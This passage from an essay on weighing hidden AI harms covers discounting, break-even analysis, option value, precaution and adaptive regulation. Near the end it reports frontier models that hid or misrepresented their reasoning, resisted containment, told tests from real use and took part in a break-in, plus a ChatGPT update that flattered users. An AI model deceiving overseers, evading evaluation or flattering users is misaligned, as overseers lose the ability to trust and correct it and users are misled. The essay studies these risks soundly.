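The dispute affects fewer AI decisions than it may seem to. It doesn't affect the 100,000 cases, unless one thinks, as some of Scanlon's followers do, that a tiny chance of grave harm gives a person only a tiny complaint. It also doesn't affect small harms that accumulate in the same person. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button that raises a thousand victims' pain by an amount too small to notice. By the end, every victim is in agony. A chatbot that makes one user slightly more suspicious in each conversation could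 do this kind of harm, and Taurek's argument gives no reason to ignore it, because one person suffers all of it.

The remaining harms, such as the wasted minutes, stay trivial for everyone. They belong in their own row, so that a reader who thinks no number of them can outweigh a death can cross out the row and see whether the decision changes.

### Discounting

Economists usually count a future cost or benefit for less than a present one. At a discount rate r, a harm D that occurs t years from now counts as

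D / (1 + r)ᵗ

so 1,000 deaths forty years from now count as about 453 at 2 percent a year, 307 at 3 percent and 67 at 7 percent. Suppose, then, that a system prevents 300 deaths this year and erodes skills in a way that causes 1,000 deaths in forty years. It fails at 2 percent, roughly breaks even at 3 and passes easily at 7.

The best argument for discounting lives is consistency with discounting money. In 1983, Emmett Keeler and Shan Cretin showed that an analyst who discounts money but not lives will always prefer to wait. If $10 million saves one life today, the same sum invested at 3 percent for forty years grows to $32.6 million, which saves more than three lives at the same price. The same comparison favors waiting every year, so the analyst never spends the money and saves nobody.

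Parfit thought such arguments confused money with people. Money can grow if invested, which may be a reason to spend it later, but that doesn't make a later death matter less. The argument also assumes that someone sets the money aside. A hospital that saves on radiologists today is unlikely to put the savings in a fund for patients in 2066. Over long periods, discounting gives results that almost nobody accepts. At 5 percent a year, one death next year outweighs a billion deaths in 500 years. In 1928, the economist Frank Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible" to value later enjoyments less just because they are later.

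Future harms may deserve less weight because they are less likely to happen. Doctors may be able to cure the cancer by then, or the software may no longer be in use. An analyst who thinks so should lower the probability of the harm rather than account for this in the discount rate, since a fixed yearly rate would shrink certain and uncertain harms alike. Rising incomes give future harms more weight. If the value of a statistical life grows by 1 percent a year, then at a 2 percent discount rate the 1,000 deaths count as about 674.

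### Break-even analysis

Often the analyst can estimate the benefit and roughly how bad the hidden harm would be, but not how likely it is. Let B be the yearly benefit, L the loss if the hidden harm occurs, and p the yearly chance that it does. On average the system does more good than harm if B is greater than p × L, so the benefit is cancelled when

p > B / L

If diagnostic software prevents 100 deaths a year across a country's hospitals, and a shared fault would cause 2,000 deaths before anyone caught it, the expected benefits and harms are equal when the chance of a fault is 100 ÷ 2,000, or 5 percent a year. Deciding whether to use the software then requires knowing only whether the true chance is above 1 in 20. If the engineers' estimates range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, their disagreement doesn't affect the decision. If the estimates range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 5, the chance of a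 fault is the number most worth spending money to learn.

The method also works on harms spread over many people. A health chatbot that prevents 50,000 deaths a year among a billion users causes as many deaths as it prevents if it kills 1 user in 20,000 a year. To rule out that rate, a developer would have to follow 60,000 users for a year without a single death from the chatbot, and would have to distinguish those deaths from all others. A pilot with 3,000 users is far too small to do this.

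Applying the formula to each hidden harm separately is a misuse, because ten harms may each fall below the threshold and together exceed it. The formula also treats the decision as final, so it ignores option value, the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known.

The worst problem arises when L has no limit. If the imagined loss is the death of all eight billion people, the same software breaks even at a 1 in 80 million chance per year of causing it. No record or expert survey can distinguish 1 in 10 million from 1 in a billion, so the formula gives no usable answer. Including future generations in L lowers the threshold further, until every system fails. Refusing a system fails too, since someone can always imagine a plague that the system would have helped to stop. In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman found a related problem in climate policy, where the average loss is infinite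 if the probability of larger losses doesn't fall fast enough as the losses grow.

The analyst can limit L to losses with a describable mechanism, and count only the change in probability that this deployment makes. Mammogram software, for example, adds practically nothing to the chance of human extinction. Break-even analysis is the wrong tool for a system that plausibly does add to it. Wiener argues that such extreme risks make the strongest case for precautions, because nobody would be left to learn from the mistake, but he adds that the precautions may carry catastrophic risks of their own.

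### Circular A-4

Circular A-4 is the White House budget office's guidance to US agencies on analyzing major regulations. It doesn't bind a hospital or a taxi company, but it is a good checklist. Agencies must compare alternatives against a baseline, put effects into numbers and then dollars where they can, and describe the rest. They must also count harmful and beneficial side effects. When effects they can't quantify may matter, they should run a break-even (or "threshold") analysis.

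The version of Circular A-4 in force dates from September 2003, when John Graham, co-author of *Risk vs. Risk*, ran the office that reviews regulations. Under it, agencies report results at discount rates of both 3 and 7 percent, and may add a lower rate when effects reach future generations. They also describe separately who gains and who loses.

The Biden administration replaced the 2003 Circular A-4 in November 2023. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* traces the changes, which included a default discount rate of 2 percent, up from 1.7 in the draft, and the option of giving more weight to gains and losses of poorer people. Public Citizen (2023), a consumer group, had supported the lower rate, arguing that high rates favor companies' short-term costs over the public's long-term benefits. Little more than a year later, in the White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*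 (2025), President Trump directed the budget office to revoke the new version and reinstate the 2003 text.

Critics think the order broke the law. *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, by EDGI, a group that monitors environmental data, cites the Regulatory Right-to-Know Act, which calls for outside peer review of such guidance. Graham and Noe (2026), who both worked in the reviewing office under George W. Bush, expect some of the Biden-era ideas to return in modified form. For now, a US agency weighing slow harms from AI would have to include an estimate at a 7 percent discount rate, which counts a death in forty years as one-fifteenth of a death today.

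### Who gains and who loses

Adding up gains and losses treats everyone as one person, but airbags saved some people and killed others. Economists usually accept such a tradeoff if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, even if no compensation is paid.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that new software finds 30 more cancers among 9,000 women with ordinary breast tissue and misses 5 more among 1,000 women with dense tissue. Overall, it finds 25 more cancers, but the women with dense tissue are worse off, and the other women's gains don't make up for that. Counting the groups separately also points to a better option here, which is to have two radiologists keep reading the dense scans.

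The 2023 circular gave a dollar more weight the poorer its recipient, so a dollar to someone at half the median income counted for about 2.6 times as much as a dollar to someone at the median. Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* argues that many agencies could do this. Opponents answer that taxes and benefits redistribute money more efficiently than regulations can, and that an analyst who chooses the weights can choose the result. Income weights would not help the women with dense tissue, because their complaint depends on how the harm is distributed, which a separate row for each group shows without any weights.

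### The case against counting

Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling made the fullest case against this approach in *Priceless* (2004). They argued that prices for life and health have no real meaning, that discounting trivializes harm to later generations, and that whatever analysts can't price tends to count as zero. Bogen reports in *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* that Ralph Nader saw risk estimation as an excuse for delay and thought it sought precision where none was possible. Nader had in mind harms already obvious to the people suffering them.

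The history of asbestos regulation is evidence for the charge that weighing costs and benefits delays protection. The EPA banned most asbestos products in 1989. A federal court threw out most of the ban in 1991, partly because the agency had not properly weighed the costs and benefits of milder measures. The EPA did not ban the last type still in use until 2024.

The history of leaded gasoline offers evidence both for and against cost-benefit analysis. In 1985 the EPA cut the lead allowed in gasoline by about 90 percent, helped by an analysis that put the benefits far above the costs. But Ackerman, Heinzerling and Rachel Massey argued in 2005 that the same kind of analysis would have come out against the first restrictions in the early 1970s, when researchers could not yet put numbers on most of the harm to children. Our knowledge of diffuse harm from AI is closer to that earlier stage. Cost-benefit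 analysis can also slow the repeal of protections. The Center for Progressive Reform, which often criticizes the method, thought several analyses from Trump's first term were sloppy, but concluded that White House review had seemed a formidable barrier to reckless deregulation.

The usual reply to Ackerman and Heinzerling is that people who refuse to count harms still weigh them when they decide. If a hospital turns down software expected to prevent 100 deaths a year because of a fault nobody has estimated, it acts as if the fault would cause more than 100 deaths a year on average, while installing the software implies a lower figure.

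This reply is weaker than its defenders sometimes suggest. People may refuse for reasons that aren't estimates, such as a promise to patients that a doctor will read every scan. Bogen also cites the risk communication expert Peter Sandman, who defined risk as hazard plus outrage and warned that experts who dismiss the outrage also lose the public's trust in their numbers. But someone who refuses on principle can still say how many deaths they would accept to keep the principle, and a hospital that owes its patients an explanation should probably give them that number.

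## Choosing when the hidden harm stays uncertain

When plausible estimates of a hidden harm fall on both sides of the break-even point, the decision-maker needs a rule for acting without an agreed probability. There are several such rules, and they can give different answers in the same case.

### A trial before a full launch

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a health service is considering using diagnostic software for two years. At full scale the software prevents 100 deaths a year. There is a chance q that it also has a hidden flaw that would kill 1,000 people. The service could instead run a one-year trial at a tenth of the scale, which would prevent 10 deaths and, if the flaw exists, cause 100. The trial would also reveal whether the flaw exists. If it does, the service would withdraw the software, and if not, it would deploy the software fully in the second year.

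| Choice | Net deaths prevented if there is no flaw | If there is a flaw | On average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy fully | 200 | −800 | 200 − 1,000q |
| Trial first | 110 | −90 | 110 − 200q |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The trial is better than full deployment when 110 − 200q is greater than 200 − 1,000q, that is, when q is above about 11 percent. It is better than refusing when q is below 55 percent.

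An analyst who compared only full deployment with refusal would choose full deployment at q = 15 percent and refusal at 30 percent, but the trial is better in both cases. At 15 percent, full deployment prevents a net 50 deaths and the trial prevents 80. At 30 percent, full deployment falls far short of breaking even, but the trial still prevents 50.

The trial does better because the service can stop after seeing the results. If it had to go on to full deployment whatever the trial found, the average would be only 110 − 1,100q. The value of being able to stop, called the option value, is therefore 900q, or 135 deaths at q = 15 percent. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described option value in 1974 for the decision whether to develop a wild area, and Claude Henry published the same idea that year. They showed that a planner who simply uses average values will take irreversible steps too readily,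 even if the planner is not averse to risk.

The result depends on the trial finding the flaw. If the trial misses it, the service goes on to deploy fully and the 1,000 people die as well. With these numbers, a trial with less than about a 61 percent chance of finding the flaw is not the best choice for any value of q. Many AI trials would have a lower chance than that of finding diffuse harms. A year is too short to show whether trainees are failing to learn, and a small fleet of taxis would not have overwhelmed Waymo's remote staff.

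### Five rules for the same decision

The averages in the table follow Wiener's rule, which is to choose the option that removes the most harm after subtracting the harm it adds. He rejects both "do no harm", which would rule out even the trial, and ignoring side effects, which would always favor full deployment. He also counts the burden of analysis, so, as in the screening example, a study is worth the delay only when the flaw is likely enough.

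The main objection is that the rule needs a value for q. That is reasonable for a known technology, but estimates for new kinds of AI harm can differ by a factor of a hundred, and the answer then depends on whose estimate the analyst uses.

Precaution avoids the problem by putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to deploy. Its best-known success is the American response to thalidomide, a sedative that a company applied to sell in the United States in 1960. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, kept asking for better evidence of safety. By the end of 1961, doctors in Europe and Australia had linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected at least 10,000 babies worldwide but very few in the United States. Waiting did little harm because patients had other sedatives.

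Sunstein's objection that delay has victims too applies when the new product does something the old ones can't. In the earlier break-even example, the developer would have to show that the shared fault has less than a 5 percent chance of occurring each year. By the rule of three, a record with no such faults can show that only after 60 years of use, and the software can't build that record while a precautionary rule keeps it out of use. A precautionary regulator therefore has to accept other evidence, such as deliberate tests, or allow a trial. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* advises setting limits with a margin for error and erring "on the side of safety" when data are scarce. That is sensible for a weapon, but for a cancer test it is less clear which choice is safer, because delaying a useful test can also harm patients.

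Maximin means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the table, that option is refusal. The philosopher John Rawls defended maximin for choices in which nobody can estimate the odds, the alternatives could end intolerably, and people have little to gain beyond what the safe option guarantees. The economist John Harsanyi replied in 1975 that anyone who lived by it would turn down a much better job in another city because the plane might crash. Maximin also gives no guidance when every option has the same worst outcome. If a powerful AI might kill everyone, and a plague it could have prevented might also kill everyone, maximin ranks accepting the AI and refusing it equally.

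A relative of maximin measures each option's regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best choice in hindsight, and picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. If there is no flaw, refusing forgoes 200 lives and the trial forgoes 90. If there is a flaw, full deployment is 800 worse than refusing and the trial is 90 worse. The rule therefore favors the trial, whose largest regret is 90, without any estimate of q. The economist Li Gan uses the rule in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) to divide an AI company's computing power before anyone knows how well safety research works. But the rule would still favor the trial if the chance of a flaw were one in a million, when full deployment could be expected to save about 90 more lives.

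The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor want policymakers to spend less effort estimating q and more reducing the damage. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no sound basis, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. They recommend reducing uncertainty first, for example by monitoring how people use AI and requiring reports of failures. They also favor resilience, which means preparing to limit harm and recover from it.

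Resilience can change the decision in the example. Suppose backup staff and a plan for withdrawing the software would cut the deaths from the flaw by 70 percent at any scale. Full deployment would then be worth 200 − 300q and the trial 110 − 130q, so full deployment would be better whenever q was below about 53 percent. The choice would no longer depend on whether q was 5 percent or 40 percent.

This approach suits ordinary technology best. It offers less guidance on whether to deploy a particular system now, and it can't help with a harm that leaves nobody to recover. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some of their measures, such as encouraging open models, might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They would pursue those measures cautiously and be ready to change course, though nobody can recall an open model after its release.

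### The case against waiting

The best-known calculation of the harm caused by delay concerns driverless cars. RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, compares allowing the cars on sale in the United States when they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. Kalra and Groves modeled 500 possible futures, varying how fast people adopt the cars, how fast the cars improve, how much people drive and whether ordinary cars get safer too.

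In none of them did waiting save more lives in the long run. At best the two policies came out about even, and at worst waiting cost more than half a million lives. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out one pair of futures in detail:

| | Sold when 10 percent safer | Sold when nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| On sale from | 2020 | 2040 |
| Share of driving reaches 80 percent | 2060 | 2070 |
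| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The difference is about 26,000 lives for each year of delay. Most of it arises because the early cars are nearly perfect by 2035, five years before the late ones go on sale. They have this lead because the model assumes that cars improve by driving on real roads. Someone who thinks that simulation and supervised testing can also improve the software would expect fewer deaths from waiting.

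Waymo's record suggests that the choice was less stark than in the model. The 82 percent reduction in injury crashes is within RAND's "nearly perfect" range, if injuries are a fair guide to deaths. A small commercial fleet reached that level in 271 million miles, less than a hundredth of one percent of what Americans drive in a year, and nobody had to sell millions of barely better cars first. This weakens the case for releasing a mediocre system so that it can learn, and strengthens the case against delaying a good one, because each year of delay now forgoes a larger benefit. If cars with half the human death rate took over 1 percent of American driving, they would prevent roughly 200 deaths a year.

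RAND's model counts road deaths and leaves out the days when a whole fleet stops. It also leaves out public anger, which Kalra thought might halt the industry after a single bad crash. A test came in October 2023, when a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, struck a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding its taxi service the following year, but Waymo kept expanding. So the backlash ended one company and spared the industry. Kalra herself thought the right moment was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. (Her husband was a co-founder of Nuro, a driverless vehicle company. RAND disclosed this and said that he had no influence on the report.)

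RAND's argument and the two-year example are compatible. In both, use is the way to learn, and the worst kind of waiting is waiting without learning anything.

### When the first mistake is final

Wiener advises learning by experience, but he exempts existential risks, those that could end all life or civilization, because a trial is useful only if people survive to act on its results. The chance of catastrophe also affects the calculation differently from other risks, because the loss includes all later benefits.

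The economist Charles Jones worked out the simplest version in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). Suppose AI raises consumption by a fraction g each year but carries a yearly chance δ of killing everyone. After T years of use, people consume c = c₀e^(gT) and the chance that they are still alive is e^(−δT). Society picks T to maximize

u(c) × e^(−δT)

where u is the well-being that a person gets from consuming c. It should stop when

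u(c) / (u′(c) × c) = g / δ

The left side is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption, which is about six for Americans today. If g is 10 percent and δ is 1 percent, one more year of AI adds a tenth of a year's consumption and carries a 1 percent risk of losing something worth six years' consumption, an expected loss of 0.06. The gain is larger, so society goes ahead. If δ is 2 percent, the expected loss is 0.12 and society should never start.

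As people grow richer, an extra dollar means less to them and staying alive means more, so the left side rises until it reaches 10 and society stops. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. Jones tries two common assumptions, with g at 10 percent and δ at 1 percent:

| Value of extra consumption | Years of AI use | Growth in consumption | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
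| Falls slowly (logarithmic utility) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| Falls faster (risk aversion of 2) | 4.5 | 1.6-fold | 4% |

Few people would knowingly accept a one in three chance of extinction for any amount of wealth, which is a reason to doubt the first assumption. Longer life changes the answer more than wealth does. Someone with 40 years left would break even in expected years of life on a 50 percent chance of dying now if surviving gave them 80 years, even if they cared little about money. The calculation leaves out people not yet born, and counting them would favor stopping sooner.

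The model also treats δ as a fixed and known number, so society can only go ahead or stop. In a later paper, which he lists in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025), Jones considers spending to lower the risk. He notes that the United States gave up about 4 percent of a year's output during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a roughly 0.3 percent risk of death. If the risk from AI is at least that large, he argues, similar spending on safety could be worthwhile.

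### Learning before the damage is done

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman instead model a society that learns over time whether a new technology is open to disastrous misuse. The best path is therefore to adopt it gradually, usually slowly at first and faster later. If the damage would be large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster growth calls for slower adoption, because a more powerful technology does more harm if people come to depend on it before learning that it is unsafe. Without regulation, companies adopt it too fast because they don't bear all the harm.

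Gans (2024) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion by changing the assumption about how society learns of harms. If harms come to light only through use, holding the technology back keeps them hidden, and faster adoption is generally better, especially when people can reverse it. The disagreement is therefore about facts that an analyst can investigate for each system. A hospital can learn whether a published attack method works on its network just by waiting, but it has to use the software to learn whether doctors stop checking it. When the harm is both irreversible and impossible to discover without use, neither model is very reassuring.

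Safety research offers a way to learn without use. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator could promise both a limit on the monthly chance of catastrophe and a limit on how far AI development falls behind schedule. The monthly chance, or hazard, is

[h(F) + k(F) × Ḟ] × e^(−S)

where F is the capability of the best model and Ḟ is the speed at which it rises. The term h(F) is the danger of having such a model in operation, and k(F) is the danger of each step to a stronger one. S is accumulated safety knowledge, which reduces both.

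Gan takes the scenario's numbers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance that humans permanently lose control. The regulator wants to keep the hazard to no more than about 5 percent a month and the delay to no more than 12 months, after which a rival would catch up. By the end, the hazard from operating the strongest model is 57 times the limit, so safety research has to halve it almost six times. If all computing power goes to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, or about 17 months for all of them, and the regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12-month delay. The regulator therefore can't meet both limits if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes.

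One plan that works at 69 percent is to spend the first year entirely on safety research and then follow the original development plan a year late. Computing power grows so fast that the delayed work needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, which leaves the rest for more safety research. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 8 percent, but customers get nothing for two and a half years.

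Slowing down can also increase the danger. If safety research achieves nothing, stretching the 18 months to 30 by limiting capability research raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because each dangerous model operates for longer while the dangers of the steps stay the same. Pauses also become less valuable over time. In the scenario, a pause that keeps the usual share of computing power on safety stops being worthwhile after month 16, when the current model is already dangerous and little development remains that new knowledge could make safer.

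These figures follow from one group's judgments. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard. Still, his calculation narrows the disagreement. Two people who both want to pause should want pauses of very different lengths if one thinks safety research works well and the other thinks no research will be enough.

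### Catastrophes on both sides

Wiener warns that precautions against one catastrophe can make another more likely. AI might help detect a new virus early or design a vaccine in time. Gan summarizes work by Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner showing that faster technological development can lower total risk if staying at the current level of technology is also dangerous.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that pandemics, nuclear war and other threats carry a 0.1 percent yearly chance of ending civilization, and that advanced AI would halve it. Suppose also that building the AI carries a one-time 2 percent chance of ending civilization. The AI would have to operate for 40 years to offset its own risk. Delaying it by a year adds 0.05 percentage points of risk from the other threats, so the delay is worthwhile if a year of safety work would cut the AI's risk by more than that, to below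 1.95 percent.

The answer changes if we count ordinary deaths. About 0.75 percent of the world's people die each year. If the AI would prevent half of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to the deaths of nearly 0.4 percent of people, and safety work would have to remove almost a fifth of the AI's risk each year to justify the delay. In a 2026 working paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers the timing of superintelligence from the standpoint of people alive today. Anyone who also counts the future generations who would never exist if humanity went extinct will accept far longer delays. Better estimates would not settle this disagreement because it is about values.

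Restricting AI to a few companies creates a similar tradeoff. Governments can monitor them more easily than thousands of users, but Narayanan and Kapoor warn that this concentration creates single points of failure and leaves fewer outsiders able to study the models well enough to find their flaws.

### Release, keep inside, or stop

In 2026 the leading AI companies faced this choice with their strongest models. In August, Anthropic described an unreleased model that its staff used heavily for coding and generating data, and had no plans to sell it (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). OpenAI was slowing the release of a model called Astra because it couldn't rule out dangerous hacking abilities. Anthropic said its most capable models did not require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its risk report (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first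 in AI safety standoff*, 2026). In September OpenAI chose a middle course, deciding to release Astra broadly but initially limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026).

By November the argument inside both companies had moved on to whether they could safely release their strongest models at all. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates spoke to Mills (2026) for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, and they said many employees no longer believed the companies could. Internal tests had shown that the models were hard to contain, and some models hid their reasoning or wrote misleading accounts of it. Some employees thought researchers could fix these problems. Others wanted the companies to stop training new models, and some favored keeping the best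 models in-house and selling access only through particular products.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied more pointedly, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It said its responsibility began in training and covered its own use of its models, and that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. It also pointed out that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

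The employees' fears come from unnamed sources, and the article doesn't establish how many people share them. Anthropic's point about internal models has better evidence. Mills reports that unreleased models were responsible for the July break-in at Hugging Face, so withholding a model from customers did not keep it off other people's computers.

Gan's two kinds of danger help show what each option would achieve. Keeping a model inside the company protects the public from malicious customers and from depending on a faulty product, but the company still runs the model and may use it to build a stronger one sooner. It also leaves a few companies with abilities nobody else has and gives outsiders less chance to discover what is wrong with it. Stopping training removes the danger from the next model but not from the models already running, and a company that stops alone may simply lose its lead.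 A pause by several companies would avoid that problem only while the companies outside it remained behind.

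## Deploying so that hidden harm is found and can be undone

In 1980 David Collingridge described the control dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they know too little about its harms to know what to change. Once the harms are clear, companies, workers and customers depend on the technology and resist its removal. In 1930 General Motors could have dropped Freon at little cost but knew of no reason to. By the time chemists found one in 1974, a large industry depended on Freon and resisted its removal.

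Parson (2016), in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, argues that the dilemma is real but that societies have often got around it. Engineers could not predict every way a reactor or an airliner might fail, but because there were few operators and designs were standard, regulators could still require backup systems and training. Harms are harder to manage when they depend on how people respond to a technology, as loss of skill does, or when the technology is so loosely defined that rules miss their target. Parson lists AI among these loosely defined technologies.

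Anyone deploying an AI system can ease the dilemma by learning about harms sooner and keeping the system removable for longer. The table lists measures in the order a hospital might set them up.

| Measure | What it detects or prevents | Main cost | Makes it easier to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for a risk-superior option | Prevents harms that a better design avoids | Design time | See and undo harm, by leaving less of it |
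| Release in stages | Detects fast, common harms and limits how many people they reach | Delayed benefits | See and undo harm |
| Keep a comparison group without the AI | Detects gradual harm | The group misses the benefits | See harm |
| Keep people in practice | Prevents loss of skill | Some work done less well | Undo harm |
| Use more than one supplier | Prevents everyone from losing service at once | Extra contracts and training | Undo harm |
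| Set indicators and stopping thresholds | Detects decline before people get used to it | Testing time and false alarms | See and undo harm |
| Rehearse withdrawal | Detects hidden dependence | Planned disruption | Undo harm |

### Design and stages

A system is easiest to redesign before staff have built routines around it. In the Turkish school trial, new instructions and some added material were enough to avoid the harm the plain chatbot caused.

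Staged deployment works best on harms that are quick and easy to recognize. Suppose a health chatbot seriously harms 1 user in 10,000 each month. With 1,000 users, the chance of seeing at least one case in a month is about 10 percent. With 30,000 users, the chance is 95 percent, and the chatbot would harm three people on average. Releasing it to a million users at once would harm about 100 people in the same month. But the three cases would reveal the problem only if someone could connect them to the chatbot. If the harm is depression, which is common anyway, nobody would notice three extra cases among 30,000 people.

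A staged rollout can also miss harms that arise only at full scale, such as the backlog of requests to Waymo's remote staff. An operator can simulate the next stage in advance, for instance by running a few dozen cars on a closed site with a tenth of the usual remote staff.

Testing a model before release is becoming a weaker substitute for releasing it in stages. According to the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected until after release.

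### Comparison groups and practice

A comparison group helps to show whether a slow change comes from the AI or from something else, such as the extra patients in the Polish colonoscopy study. The easiest way to get one is to randomize the order in which hospitals receive the system. Some hospitals have to wait in any case, so the later ones lose nothing by serving as the comparison. But the comparison ends when the last hospital receives the system, which is usually too soon to detect a gradual harm.

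If the software works, keeping it out of some hospitals for longer means more deaths. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it prevents 100 deaths a year across 100 hospitals, and that five hospitals go without it for five years. In those five hospitals, 25 more people would die. Suppose also a 10 percent chance that the software does a gradual harm that kills 200 people a year, and that comparing the five hospitals with the rest would reveal it two years sooner. Keeping the five without the software would then save 40 lives on average, more than the 25 lost, and be worth doing. If the chance were 5 percent, it would save only 20, and all the hospitals should have the software.

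To detect loss of skill, a hospital can form the comparison group from its staff instead of its patients. Some trainees read scans without seeing the software's output, and a senior radiologist runs the software on the same scans before any patient hears a result. Patients still benefit from the software, but the extra step takes senior radiologists' time.

Experienced staff also need practice working without the software, so that they can catch its mistakes and manage when it is unavailable. If the software raises adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points, as in the pooled colonoscopy trials, switching it off one day in 20 lowers a clinic's average detection rate by about 0.4 points. The unaided days also serve as a small withdrawal test. Practicing on old recordings would not reduce detection for patients, but doctors may be less attentive when no patient is waiting.

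### Suppliers, thresholds and rehearsals

Using two suppliers gives the hospital a fallback and a source of data, though some patients get the weaker program. If the two programs start to disagree more often than before, either one of the programs has changed or the patients have.

A stopping threshold is a test result, agreed before launch, that will make the hospital act. Suppose 20 radiologists each read 50 old scans that contain a cancer, mixed in with normal ones, and find 80 percent of the cancers without software. The hospital repeats the test every quarter with new scans, and has agreed to suspend the software if the radiologists find 77 percent or less. If nobody has lost skill, chance will trigger a suspension in about 5 percent of tests. If the radiologists' true detection rate has fallen by 5 percentage points, each test has about an 86 percent chance of triggering a suspension.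 A hospital with only two radiologists would get a false alarm from nearly a third of its tests, so small hospitals would need to pool their results.

A false alarm does less harm if the first response is mild, such as more unaided practice. Agreeing on the threshold in advance matters because people who benefit from a system tend to read ambiguous data in its favor. Parson cites a 1993 paper by Donald Ludwig, Ray Hilborn and Carl Walters, who argued that political pressure pushes officials toward optimistic estimates of fish stocks, which leads to overfishing.

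Rehearsing an outage reveals dependence that nobody planned. Netflix engineers wrote a program that shuts down the company's servers at random during working hours, so that weaknesses appear while staff are there to fix them. A hospital could similarly switch off its mammogram software for a day at one clinic. If the clinic had reduced its staff to match the 44 percent cut in reading from the Swedish trial, they would have nearly 80 percent more to read than usual that day. The clinic should decide beforehand which scans can wait.

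### Two harms from one chatbot

In April 2025 OpenAI caught one harm from ChatGPT within days. On April 25 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that led the model to flatter users and agree with them too readily. Staff watched early usage and complaints over the weekend, and on Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

Staged deployment had failed to stop the update. Some expert testers had told OpenAI that the model seemed slightly off, but the company's standard tests looked good and users in a small trial liked the new version. OpenAI released it, a decision it later called wrong. None of its tests before release measured flattery, and users' approval was a poor indicator of the problem because flattery pleases users.

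Earlier that month, a 16-year-old in California had died by suicide. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes his conversations with ChatGPT, which contained harmful advice and 1,275 mentions of suicide, spread over months and many chats. His parents' lawsuit alleges that OpenAI's software had flagged hundreds of his messages and that nobody intervened. OpenAI denied responsibility and told the court that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. The company had already acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, and it added parental controls that September.

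If the lawsuit's claims are true, OpenAI had an indicator but no threshold that made anyone act on it. The flattery was easier to catch because many users saw it at once and could compare it with the model's behavior the week before, whereas in this case the evidence had built up in one person's account.

The same model later became hard to remove. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model, then restored GPT-4o within days for paying customers after they protested. It did not retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT until February 2026. Some of those customers had grown attached to the model's warmth, the same quality that worried critics.

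### Rules that expect to change

Regulators face the control dilemma too, since early rules will probably be wrong and late ones will meet resistance. In 2019 Lori Bennear and Jonathan Wiener recommended planned adaptive regulation, in which a rule sets its own review dates and specifies what data to collect. Wiener describes several forms. Some US agencies already review standards every five or ten years. A regulator can license a new drug or vehicle for a small group and widen the group as evidence comes in, which amounts to staged deployment by law. A rule can also adjust automatically when a measurement passes a set threshold. Wiener wants reviews to count side effects as well as intended benefits, since a serious harm caused by the rule is a reason to revise it.

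This flexibility has drawbacks. Someone has to pay to collect the data and decide the same question repeatedly, and companies that invested under the old rule lose out when it changes. A hospital will hesitate to buy ten-year equipment under a rule that may last two. Each review is also a new opportunity for lobbying, and agencies miss their deadlines. The EPA, for example, must review its main air quality limits every five years and has often been late.

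Wiener thinks the approach suits problems where people are likely to learn a lot, which probably include AI. Parson adds that rules adopted in ignorance must be able to loosen as well as tighten. He would also give technical agencies more power to revise them, though he concedes this raises questions about democratic legitimacy.

### What current rules require

The table compares four sets of rules that apply to AI, two of them written by governments for particular uses.

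| Rules | Role of benefits | Gradual harm | Who decides | What triggers withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | None in deciding whether a risk is acceptable | Partly covered | The developer, which reports to the EU's AI Office | Risk that is unacceptable or soon will be |
| US guidance on federal agencies' high-impact AI | Agencies compare them with the existing process | Covered only through general monitoring | An agency official, who signs for the risk | Failure to follow the required practices |
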